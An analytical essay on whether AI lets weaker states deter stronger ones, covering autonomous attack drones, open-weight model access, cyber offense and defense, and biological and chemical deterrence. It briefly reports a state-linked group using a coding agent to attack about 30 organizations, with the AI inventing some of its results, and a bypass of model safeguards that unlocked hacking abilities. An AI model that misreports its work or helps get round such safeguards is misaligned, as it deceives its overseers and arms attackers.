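Russia's Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, is even simpler. The pilot locks on to a target, and the software follows it as a moving shape that stands out from the background, without distinguishing a tank from a tractor. The first version reportedly cost about $300. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 of the larger Molniya-2 and only about 400 Lancets, attack drones that cost around $50,000 each.

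Small models can choose targets. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes a Russian drone called the V2U, which searches for targets and attacks them on its own. Examples that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator, so there was no control signal to jam. The drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, an object-detection model from 2020, so Russia didn't need anything close to frontier AI to build it. The V2U has caused civilian casualties, and nobody outside Russia knows how often it picks the right target.

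Coordinating large groups of drones is harder. The drones have to share data on what they have detected and hit while the enemy jams the links between them. In early 2025 Ukraine was still running small experiments. The Russian company Kronshtadt promised in 2021 that one large drone would command ten small ones, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a system in combat, and by August 2025 the company seemed to be heading for bankruptcy. Better AI might help, but unreliable radio links and a lack of money may have been as much of a problem as the AI.

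Combining data from many sensors doesn't strictly require frontier AI either. Ukraine's Delta system takes in tens of terabytes a day from drones, satellites, microphones and text messages, and puts the results on a shared map. It relies on many small specialized models, and people still do most of the classifying of drone footage. A stronger model could take over more of that work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. A leading state would probably gain more from better software of this kind than from better guidance in each drone.

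Before a long-range strike on a Russian refinery, a Ukrainian drone operator gets a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the mission minute by minute. Analysts can write such plans for a limited number of raids, but to plan thousands of strikes at once and revise them every few minutes, a state would need models that can do the analysts' job and enough chips to run them. Designing new weapons probably requires the most capable AI, and it also requires laboratories and test ranges.

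### Where a lagging state gets its AI

Russia has mostly given up on competing at the frontier and instead adapts open-weight models, both Western (Llama and Mistral) and Chinese (Qwen and DeepSeek). Its national strategy aims to increase the country's AI computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop is roughly what 1,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022 can do, depending on the kind of arithmetic the plan counts. Leading American labs have hundreds of thousands of chips at least that fast.

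Commercial parts are easy to get. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in a Ukrainian database of parts from recovered Russian drones, more than half of them from US-based companies. Most restricted chips reach Russia through China and Hong Kong. Others come through India, including servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $50,000 per chip, that would be 6,000 chips, enough to run about 90 copies of the open-weight model Kimi K3 at the recommended 64 chips each.

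Allies can supply finished systems. In July 2026 Ukraine began receiving 50,000 drones with terminal guidance from the Swiss-American company Auterion, according to Janes, and Germany is paying for them. Russia and Iran also help each other. After the Shahed deal, they signed a memorandum on AI in 2025, and Iran has reportedly fired Russian-built Shaheds at the United Arab Emirates.

A state can also steal a model's parameters, buy access through intermediaries, or train its own model on a better one's answers (distillation). Small guidance models are easier to steal than frontier ones, because an enemy that captures a drone also captures the model on it. Ukrainian companies therefore encrypt their software. CSIS says opponents can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption slows them considerably.

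### What runs short

Ukraine now assembles 99% of its drones itself but still imports many of the components, according to ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. The Snake Island Institute says that Chinese export restrictions have tripled some prices overnight and stopped production lines because they lacked parts that cost pennies. Batteries, motor magnets and chips are all vulnerable to these restrictions.

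Export controls restrict data centers much more than drones. A drone needs one small board, such as the Nvidia Jetson Orin that Ukrainian experts found in the V2U. Civilian robots use the same kind of board. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of the best chips, which are harder to smuggle. So the controls do little to stop terminal guidance, but they make it harder for a lagging state to catch up in planning and weapons design.

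Factories may limit drone production less than money and parts do. The KSE Institute (2025) puts Ukraine's capacity at 10 million drones a year, but Ukraine made only about four million in 2025.

Training data goes out of date. In 2022 a team of Ukrainian volunteers trained models to spot Russian vehicles on footage from roadside cameras. When Russia retreated from northern Ukraine, its vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads and the models lost much of their value. The team then had to collect and label drone footage, with help from volunteers and companies. Both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage, so the data needs constant updating. A country at peace could train on public pictures of its opponent's vehicles, but it would have far fewer pictures of vehicles under nets, in smoke, or half hidden in a tree line.

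A state that downloaded every model Russia uses would also need an organization to train people to use them. Bondar concludes that training matters more than hardware on the battlefield. Russia's official military schools adapted slowly, and volunteers set up drone schools that changed their lessons as the equipment changed. In 2024 the defense ministry copied them with Rubicon, a center whose instructors also fight. Ukrainian units soon noticed better Russian coordination and more attacks on their antennas and satellite terminals.

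### Whether the superpowers' data will decide it

The Carnegie AI Safety Initiative essay argues that AI will soon take the advantage away from weaker states. It predicts that language models will run on drones and direct their vision, navigation and flight software, so one person could command a swarm in ordinary language. Weaker states could afford small language models too, but the essay argues that a drone's effectiveness is limited by the information it receives. The United States and China have by far the most satellites, aircraft and other sensors to supply that information.

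In the opening strikes on Iran, data about a target had to leave the country, pass through the Maven targeting system, and come back as an order to fire, which the essay says could take hours. It says drones already circling overhead could get the data directly and strike within minutes, before a launcher could fire or move.

The publisher appears to be a Carnegie Mellon University student group, not the Carnegie Endowment, the Washington think tank. Friedman, a first-year computer science student at the university, lists a position on the group's executive board. The essay has no experiment or model, so its argument depends on whether weaker states lack the data they need.

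To defend its own territory, a weaker state mostly needs to see what is nearby, and it can do that with drones and cheap local sensors. A Ukrainian brigade needs to see the nearest few dozen kilometers, which its own drones can cover. Ukraine's Zvook stations, which listen for aircraft, cost about $500 each and can hear a drone up to 4.8 km away, so each covers about 72 square kilometers. Covering all of Ukraine would take around 8,300 stations and cost about $4.2 million, roughly the price of one Patriot missile. A real network would cost more, because several stations have to hear the same drone to locate it.

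A weaker state doesn't need much data to strike fixed targets such as refineries and ports, and commercial satellite companies sell detailed pictures of them. Finding distant ships or mobile launchers is much harder, and a weak state usually depends on others to do it. Ukraine plans its long-range strikes partly with intelligence from allies. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and cut off its access to some commercial satellite pictures. A state in conflict with the United States could expect to lose both for good, unless China or Russia helped.

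The data also has to reach the drone. If a swarm relies on a constant stream of data from satellites and aircraft, the enemy can try to jam that stream. Terminal guidance was meant to solve this same problem. The essay suggests directional optical links, which are hard to jam but need a clear line of sight.

The argument is strongest for hunting mobile launchers and drone crews deep inside a weaker state. If such hunting works, it makes counterforce strikes more effective, but it doesn't stop the weaker state's drones from hitting tanks within a few kilometers.

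### Who gains when a lab publishes its model

Open-weight models are the cheapest route for lagging states, so a leading state might want its labs to stop publishing them. Commey models what would happen. A lab has a dangerous but useful model and can keep control of it, give selected defenders early access before publishing it, or publish it at once, with or without safeguards. If the lab withholds it, "sophisticated adversaries" and "distributed defenders" look for substitutes through theft, foreign releases and other routes. Each group has a constant chance per year of finding one, so the probability that it still has none after t years is

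e^(−rate × t)

If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. The chance of still lacking a substitute after one year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have raised the defenders' chance of having the model or a substitute by then more than the adversaries' chance. Withholding the model gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

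Labs may still have reason not to publish, because small-time attackers with no other source would gain almost the full capability. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, keeping control in 18%, and publishing without safeguards in 7%. With wider ranges for the assumptions, keeping control came out best in 32%. The numbers are illustrative rather than estimates, and in the model a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing.

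The groups in the model aren't states, but the same reasoning applies to states. Russia has spies and front companies, so it resembles the sophisticated adversaries. A small country without them is more like the defenders, and might fall further behind if labs stopped publishing their AI models. A leading state also can't decide alone whether models get published. American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it has already trained.

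Weaker states have little trouble getting AI for terminal guidance, because adequate models have been free for years. Withholding AI from them matters more for planning and weapons design, where no small model is close to adequate.

### Which equalizers survive a one-year gap

A one-year lag in AI probably makes little difference to short-range attack drones. The V2U's vision model was about five years old when Ukraine examined the drone, and TFL-1 mostly has to follow a shape a person has already picked out. Long-range drones can still navigate to fixed targets, but they have to get past interceptors. Mines can work without any AI. Ballistic missiles can fly without a frontier model, but their launchers have to stay hidden from a state that has one.

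Ukraine could test part of this at little expense. Its defense ministry has a separate set of images for checking recognition models, including some of tanks that are camouflaged, under nets or in bushes. Running last year's best model and this year's on the same images would show how much a one-year lag matters. If the older model found 85% of the tanks and the newer one 90%, a lagging state could accept the difference. If the older model found only 40%, the lagging state would have to rely on pilots to find targets.

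A larger gap in AI would hurt the weaker state first where each side has to keep adapting to the other. Ukraine needs about a week to collect enough recordings for its microphones to recognize a new type of drone. If a leading state could change its decoys, jamming and flight patterns every day, models that took a week to update would always be out of date. Large coordinated raids would also suffer, because the defender could work out the attackers' pattern and adjust its defenses faster than they could respond. Cyber weapons may be even more sensitive to a lag, because a defender with a better model can find and fix the same flaws first.

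Mobile launchers, drone workshops and drone crews would probably become vulnerable next, as better AI made them easier to find. Mines and short-range drones should remain useful longest, at least against a state that wants to take territory or sail through a strait, because its forces have to come within reach. They would offer much less protection against a leading state that could get what it wanted from a distance.

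## Whether AI helps the weaker side in cyber conflict

A cyber attack can reach a leading state from anywhere, needs no launcher that a satellite could spot, and costs little to attempt. Weaker states have used such attacks to steal large sums and disrupt companies and governments, but they have not yet made a stronger state give up anything important. AI makes attacking cheaper for everyone. It also helps defenders, but mainly those who can use the best models to find flaws in their own software and install the fixes quickly, which a leading state is better placed to do.

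### Stuxnet and the claim that hacking favors the weak

People who expect cyber attacks to favor the weak usually argue that hacking tools are cheap, that defenders must protect everything at once, and that victims struggle to prove who attacked them. Rich countries also have more targets. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Erik Gartzke quotes in a skeptical article, wrote that dependence on complex computer systems creates new vulnerabilities in large states. Lohn (2025) likewise says in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that low barriers to entry may let a less advanced nation threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one.

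The case scholars have studied most is Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges before experts discovered it in 2010. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that it showed cyber weapons slightly increasing the power of strong states over weak ones, nearly the opposite of the usual claim. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange with Lucas Kello of Oxford, Lindsay cites a reported $300 million budget for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That figure left out the agencies and experts the attackers already had. Iran had neglected cheap precautions, and after the discovery it got free help from security researchers around the world.

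In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell explains why sabotage costs more than breaking into a network. Breaking in is fairly cheap, but to sabotage machinery an attacker has to know how it works. Engineers often pass that knowledge on without writing it down, so the attacker may need spies as well as hackers. Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. She also thinks much of attackers' apparent advantage comes from their having simpler goals and from defenders managing their systems badly.

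These cost comparisons are unreliable, since Lohn notes that estimates of an offensive operation's cost differ by a factor of a million. Both sides in the Stuxnet case also valued the nuclear program at far more than they spent on attacking or protecting it, so a determined government may not be deterred by the cost.

### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer of ETH Zürich argues that hackers must trade off speed, intensity of damage, and control over what happens. They work in secret through someone else's system, which takes time to learn. They understand the system less well if they hurry, and doing more damage takes more preparation and increases the risk of discovery or of something going wrong.

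Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine, where a leading cyber power had years to practice on a much weaker neighbor.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, vote unaffected |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of the Kyiv area without power for 75 minutes |
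| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Mass destruction of data, in Ukraine and far beyond |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Limited disruption |

The 2015 blackout affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population and about 0.015% of a day's electricity use. Maschmeyer thinks that only NotPetya, of the five, measurably shifted the balance of power. It also fits the theory best, since Russia got speed and intensity but lost control. The program spread around the world, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, and hit Russian companies too.

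The 2016 attack fits the theory less well, because it took the longest to prepare but had less effect than the 2015 attack. Maschmeyer still counts it as more intense, because the software could in principle have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting days. Counting damage that an attack might have done makes the theory harder to disprove. In practice, neither cyber attack came close to the effect of Russian missiles and drones, which have repeatedly cut power to millions of Ukrainians since October 2022.

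Maschmeyer (2022) adds, in a reply to a critic titled *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. That is a serious problem for a weak state, which needs an equalizer most when an invasion is weeks away.

Cyber weapons also make poor threats because they depend on secrecy. North Korea can parade its missiles without making them less dangerous, but if it revealed how it would black out an American city, engineers could fix the vulnerability. Lindsay therefore thinks hacking is more useful for espionage, piracy and protest than for coercion or conquest. According to a policy brief from International Security, the few early examples of cyberwar mostly involved capable countries attacking much weaker ones that could not easily retaliate.

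Even cyber attacks that cause damage may not make the target give in. A Carnegie Endowment paper finds that Russia's persistent cyber attacks seem to have rallied Ukrainians and their foreign backers, much as bombing civilians did in earlier wars.

### What North Korea and Iran have gained

Theft avoids most of these difficulties. A thief needs to control a system only briefly, doesn't have to understand how a power plant works, and keeps the money even if the victim discovers the theft the next morning.

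North Korea has done this better than any other state. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from another exchange, Binance, and the FBI again blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026). The Binance theft equals about a fifth of North Korea's annual economic output, if its economy is worth around $30 billion, and would buy 180,000 Shahed drones at $35,000 each. North Korea will get less than the full amount because exchanges can freeze stolen coins and launderers take a share.

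Hacking has been more valuable to North Korea as a source of income than as a weapon. Its thefts weaken sanctions, which are one of the main ways a dominant state can put pressure on a country it doesn't want to fight. The thefts don't stop or punish an attack, but they help pay for missiles and warheads, which do deter attacks.

Iran has mostly used cyberattacks for disruption. In 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, but the oil kept flowing. In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, a hacking group that researchers link to Iranian intelligence claimed an attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. The attack disrupted the company's ordering, manufacturing and shipping, but there is no sign that it slowed the American air campaign or contributed much to the June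 deal. It affected one company and its customers, far fewer people than Iran's mines and drones in the Strait of Hormuz, which affected fuel prices for every American driver.

A larger campaign against many companies at once might have done more. Iran may have lacked the people for it, a shortage AI could relieve.

### AI replaces the scarcest people

Slayton found that skilled labor, rather than technology, made up most of the cost of Stuxnet on both sides. Murphy and Stone (2025) make a similar point about hacking in general in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, citing a 2017 study that found experts took about three weeks on average to turn a software flaw into a working attack, and that their skills went out of date in about three years. If AI can do this work, a state with few experts can attempt far more attacks.

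There is already some evidence that AI can help the weaker side. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it linked to the Chinese state using Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organizations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and people had to check the AI's results because it exaggerated or invented some of them.

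AI should loosen Maschmeyer's trade-off mainly by saving time. After reaching the control systems in the 2015 operation, Russia's hackers spent another 14 months learning to operate them. A model that already knew how such equipment works might cut that to weeks. But it couldn't read what engineers at a particular plant had never written down, and it might reduce the attackers' control by acting on its own mistakes. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that attacks by the models of that time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. This is a much bigger problem for a government that wants to stay hidden in a power grid for years, or for anyone trying to sabotage a rival's AI project, than for a thief who needs an hour.

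A target's own AI tools may also give attackers new ways in. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the thieves could have done most of their work without AI, and that the new element was an AI tool belonging to Binance. A state that leads in AI will probably have the most such tools to protect.

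Lohn went through 18 arguments for why cyber conflict favors attack or defense and 48 claims about its general character, and asked how better AI would affect each. He found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest alone, and concluded there is no single answer.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders have a great advantage in looking for flaws because they can start first. A company can search all of its own code before selling it, while an attacker often sees only part of the system. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Developers fixed the flaw before anyone could use it.

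But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes a repair and users install it, and that work has fallen behind. By mid-November, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. It found that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If that percentage stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

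Microsoft can fix flaws in large numbers, but many other organizations can't. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The share may rise as maintainers work through the reports, but a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings can't deal with hundreds of them quickly.

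Publishing a patch can put users who delay installing it in more danger for a while, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Murphy and Stone are most worried about "trailing-edge organizations", which have little money and run old systems. Some whole countries are in that position. In 2022, Costa Rica declared a national emergency over a criminal ransomware campaign against its government.

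Leading states also have organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, including small hospitals and town water systems. A weaker state could probably still hurt these long after the Pentagon and the big banks had become very hard to attack. But doing so would punish civilians, which has a poor record of changing a determined government's mind.

### Why more searching could help attackers first

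*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It compares the problem to building a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, so extending it to the whole border much more than doubles its value.

In their model of software, each side finds flaws at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If the software has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, then the attacker ends up with an average of

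A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and both sides search equally hard. The middle column of this table assumes that the defender repairs everything it finds, as the model does. The last column assumes that it repairs only half, and that the attacker can use the rest.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if defender repairs all it finds | Usable if defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
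| 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 |
| 900 | 90 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

When each side finds 100 flaws, only about ten are the same, so the defender's search barely helps. More searching benefits the attacker until each side has found half of the flaws. After that, the defender has found so many that the attacker has trouble finding any it missed.

Under these assumptions, better searching can start to favor defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. If they repair only half, the attacker keeps gaining however hard both sides search. A repair rate like 4% is therefore alarming.

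The model rests on two other assumptions that AI could break. The first is that no new flaws appear, but companies are now using AI to write enormous amounts of new code. The second is that the two sides find flaws independently, but two copies of the same AI model would probably find many of the same ones, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-run effect of automated searching unclear, and expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find most of the flaws in their software faster than new ones appear.

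A difference in AI between the two sides greatly changes how many usable flaws each has. Suppose each side has 1,000 flaws in its own systems and repairs every one it finds. The leading state can find 900 of the flaws in any system, and the lagging state can find 300. The leading state therefore leaves 100 of its own flaws unrepaired, and the lagging state leaves 700. When the lagging state attacks, it has 300 × 100 ÷ 1,000, or 30 usable flaws. When the leading state attacks, it has 900 × 700 ÷ 1,000, or 630. The leading state finds three times as many flaws but has 21 times as many it can use, because it has also repaired more of its own.

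Thirty flaws may still be enough to steal from an exchange, since a thief may need only one or two. They would be much less useful in a campaign against hundreds of different systems, especially because the defender would repair each flaw after its first use.

The pattern doesn't hold for every weapon. If both sides double their missiles and interceptors, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect about twice as many missiles to get through. Interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to fill the airspace. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think they might eventually fill the airspace around a defended site, but consider this far from certain.

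### When the leader restricts its best models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department apparently acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos, the more specialized model. Foreign users got Fable back on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

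The shutdown was short, but it showed that Washington could take away a defensive tool in days, even from allies. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country could end up "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence". Its defenders, who have to follow the law, would lose access to frontier models, while its attackers could still use open-weight models or abuse commercial accounts, as the group that Anthropic detected in 2025 did.

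The warning applies best to countries such as Britain, which rely on American models and expect to keep access to them. Iran and North Korea could never count on access. For them, the danger is that American companies use restricted models to fix security flaws in American systems while American intelligence agencies use similar models to look for flaws in everyone else's.

Shared software gives the weaker side some protection. Much of the world runs the same operating systems, browsers and free programs, so when an American company fixes a flaw, users in Tehran can benefit too. But they have to install the update, which may be hard to get under sanctions. The leading state also has to report the flaws it finds, and an agency that found one in equipment used mainly by its opponents would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

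### Whether an open-weight model is good enough

Lagging states can use open-weight models, which no government can switch off once someone has downloaded them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued similarly in a joint statement in July 2026 that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000 because the knowledge spread anyway.

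Woodward and Rogoyski accept that model controls may eventually fail. But the controls may fail slowly, and a country that spends a year without the best models while attackers improve will suffer. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model, shows how far open-weight models can trail closed ones. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, K3 never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the program does, while the top closed models achieved it about 20 times on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 attack steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten tries, so it could probably break into a badly defended company.

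This gap hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker with K3 only needs to find victims it can break into, but a defender with K3 has to worry about every flaw that a better model could find, and may not know those flaws exist.

But many defensive jobs don't need the best model. An open-weight one can sort through activity logs, review code and work out which repairs are most urgent. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars to build enough computing capacity to run such models for its government and essential services. They recommend storing the models inside the country, because Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models as well. They also think a country short of money would almost certainly get more protection by improving basic security than by training its own model, since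 most attackers still get in through old flaws and weak passwords.

A leading state can also download the open-weight models its opponents use, run them on its own code and fix the flaws they find. Lagging states can't do the same with a model the leader keeps private. It would help to know how many serious flaws the best open-weight model still finds in a program after engineers have fixed those found by a stronger closed model. Software companies could measure this today. If the number were close to zero, a lagging state's hackers would depend on victims who hadn't installed their updates. If it were in the dozens, they could still break into even the leading state's best-defended networks.

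## Whether biological and chemical weapons can deter

A state that reveals its biological weapons to deter an opponent gives the opponent a chance to prepare, much as revealing a planned hack lets the target fix the flaw. In principle, biological weapons could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, and they cost less to develop, so officials have long called them, along with chemical weapons, the "poor man's atomic bomb". But it is hard to find a case in which they clearly kept a stronger state from attacking. AI will probably make them easier to build, but that does little to improve them as deterrents and may give a leading state more reason to strike first.

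### Are they really a poor man's atomic bomb?

The phrase dates from the late 1940s and caught on in Washington in the 1960s, when Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen. By 1990, US defense secretary Dick Cheney counted 23 foreign countries with confirmed or suspected chemical weapons programs. Some suspicions were wrong. After Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003, inspectors found that it had never had a biological one.

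The phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" implies that states want chemical and biological weapons because they can't get nuclear ones. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested this with data on which states sought or had each kind of weapon between 1945 and 2000. They counted 33 states that had sought chemical weapons and 16 that had sought biological ones, then estimated how having or seeking one kind changes a state's chance of starting to seek another. They found that states tend to seek the three kinds together. But once states get nuclear weapons, they lose interest in the other two and sometimes give them up, as the phrase would predict.

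Poor Toulabi's Amsterdam dissertation, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2021), disputes both Horowitz and Narang's data and their conclusion. For example, they list Afghanistan as seeking chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, although according to one of their two sources, the Afghan government was highly unlikely to have any such capability. The bigger problem is that every nuclear state in their data already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb, so it could hardly start seeking them afterwards.

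With new data, Poor Toulabi finds no significant sign that having nuclear weapons reduces interest in biological or chemical weapons. States seeking nuclear weapons were still about 2.6 times as likely to start a biological program in one version of the test, but not in the version with more controls. Neither analysis can settle much, since Horowitz and Narang's data include only five countries that ever sought nuclear and biological weapons at the same time. In both analyses, a country's income has no substantial effect on whether it seeks these weapons, which fits poorly with the theory that biological and chemical weapons are a poor country's substitute for nuclear ones.

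### What a threat needs in order to deter

Even if poor states did want chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones, the weapons might not serve that purpose. For a threat of retaliation to deter, the target has to know about it and believe it. The weapon also has to survive a first strike and do its damage where its owner intends, and the target has to be able to tell who used it. Chemical weapons fall short on different requirements than biological weapons do.

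| The threat must be | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Sometimes | Rarely, since nearly all programs are secret |
| Believed | Partly, because states have used them in war | Doubtful, because states have hardly ever used them |
| Survivable | Large stocks are hard to hide | Only while the program stays secret |
| Controllable | Mostly, since the effects stay local | Poorly, if the disease is contagious |
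| Traceable | Usually | Often not |

The main trouble with chemical weapons is that they don't do enough damage. Chapman, Elbahtimy and Martin studied two attacks by the Syrian government, in Ghouta in 2013 and on the Hama Plains in 2014, and concluded that the weapons had limited military value and provoked a strong international reaction, according to a review by Kosal (2019) in *Article Review 114*. Kosal points out that this does not explain why states have kept using them.

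Syria also made one of the few open threats, saying in 2012 that it would use its chemical weapons only against foreign attackers. After the Ghouta attack killed hundreds of civilians, the United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Syria agreed to hand over its declared stockpile. Syria could trade away the arsenal to avoid strikes, but it faced those strikes because it had used the arsenal.

Biological weapons could do far more damage than chemical weapons, but scholars disagree about whether that is enough to make them a deterrent. Susan Martin, who co-wrote the Syria study, has argued that they let even small states deter major powers from intervening. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz disagrees in *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004). The effects of a biological attack are delayed and hard to predict, unlike those of a nuclear weapon, which are immediate and known from decades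 of tests. A state retaliating after a surprise attack also can't wait for good conditions, and the target can protect itself with vaccines, drugs and masks. A state therefore can't be confident of inflicting unacceptable damage, which Koblentz considers essential to strategic deterrence.

That standard seems too strict. A president who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing 500,000 people would face an expected loss of 50,000, not far below the American death toll in Vietnam. Few aims would be worth that risk. So uncertainty about the effects doesn't by itself rule out deterrence. But the president needs some reason to think the chance is one in ten rather than one in ten thousand, and a state that keeps its weapons secret will find it hard to provide one.

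### A secret can't deter

North Korea behaved aggressively toward the United States in the late 1960s, reportedly because it thought its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong response. The Americans didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully. Koblentz reports that North Korea's leaders then moderated their behavior and reconsidered what the weapons were worth.

A nuclear state can prove its claim with a test that other countries can detect, but a state that proved it had a particular biological weapon would be telling its target what to prepare for. It could announce that it has a biological weapon without saying which one, so that nobody would know which vaccine to stockpile, but anyone can make that claim. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons, saying "We have the weapons as deterrent" (quoted by Bergen (2026), in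 *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*). The United States was already bombing Afghanistan and continued to do so.

Few governments have tried to deter others with biological weapons. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus count only two, the United States and Egypt, that publicly disclosed a biological capability while they had it. Treaties now ban biological and chemical weapons, so announcing a program would invite sanctions or even a military attack. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant because officials linked it to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda, on evidence that critics still dispute. The decision to strike would be much easier if a government had admitted to having a program.

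### Why large programs produced so little

Secrecy also makes the weapons worse. According to Cross and Carus, only about two dozen countries have had organized biological weapons programs since 1900, and most had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. The main exception was the Soviet program, which lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Yet so little is known about how the Soviet military planned to use its weapons that Cross and Carus mention doubts about whether it had a doctrine at all.

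In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame for the failures of bioweapons programs on management and organization. Money and equipment don't explain these failures. The book measures a program by how well it creates knowledge and passes it on. Scientists learn a great deal from working beside each other and can't easily write all of it down. Covert programs are bad at both creating and sharing knowledge because they keep teams apart and limit what people can tell each other.

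Governments can also lose control of programs they keep this secret. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev ordered a stop to much of the Soviet work. According to Koblentz, the general in charge inserted a loophole into the order, then didn't pass the order on to his institutes. In South Africa, the committee overseeing the program approved large sums for work it didn't understand, and some of the money was lost to fraud. A leader who isn't sure what his own scientists have built can't easily make a credible threat to use it or a credible promise to give it up.

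### Iraq in 1991

People on both sides of this argument cite the Gulf War. Iraq's chemical weapons were widely known because it had used them against Iran and Iraqi Kurds, but it kept its biological weapons secret. According to Koblentz, Iraq held mobile missiles with both kinds of warhead in reserve, and their commanders had authority to launch if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there.

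Iraq never fired these missiles, and the American-led coalition never marched on Baghdad. Each side could therefore claim to have deterred the other.

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group questioned Saddam Hussein and his officials and reported that he believed his weapons had stopped the coalition from going beyond Kuwait in 1991. But President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later said they stopped because the United Nations had authorized them only to free Kuwait, they expected Arab partners to abandon them, and they didn't want to occupy Iraq. They may have had other reasons they didn't write down, but the secret reserve can't have been one, because Iraq revealed it only in 1995. They did know about the chemical arsenal, and it hadn't stopped them from sending half a million Americans within its range.

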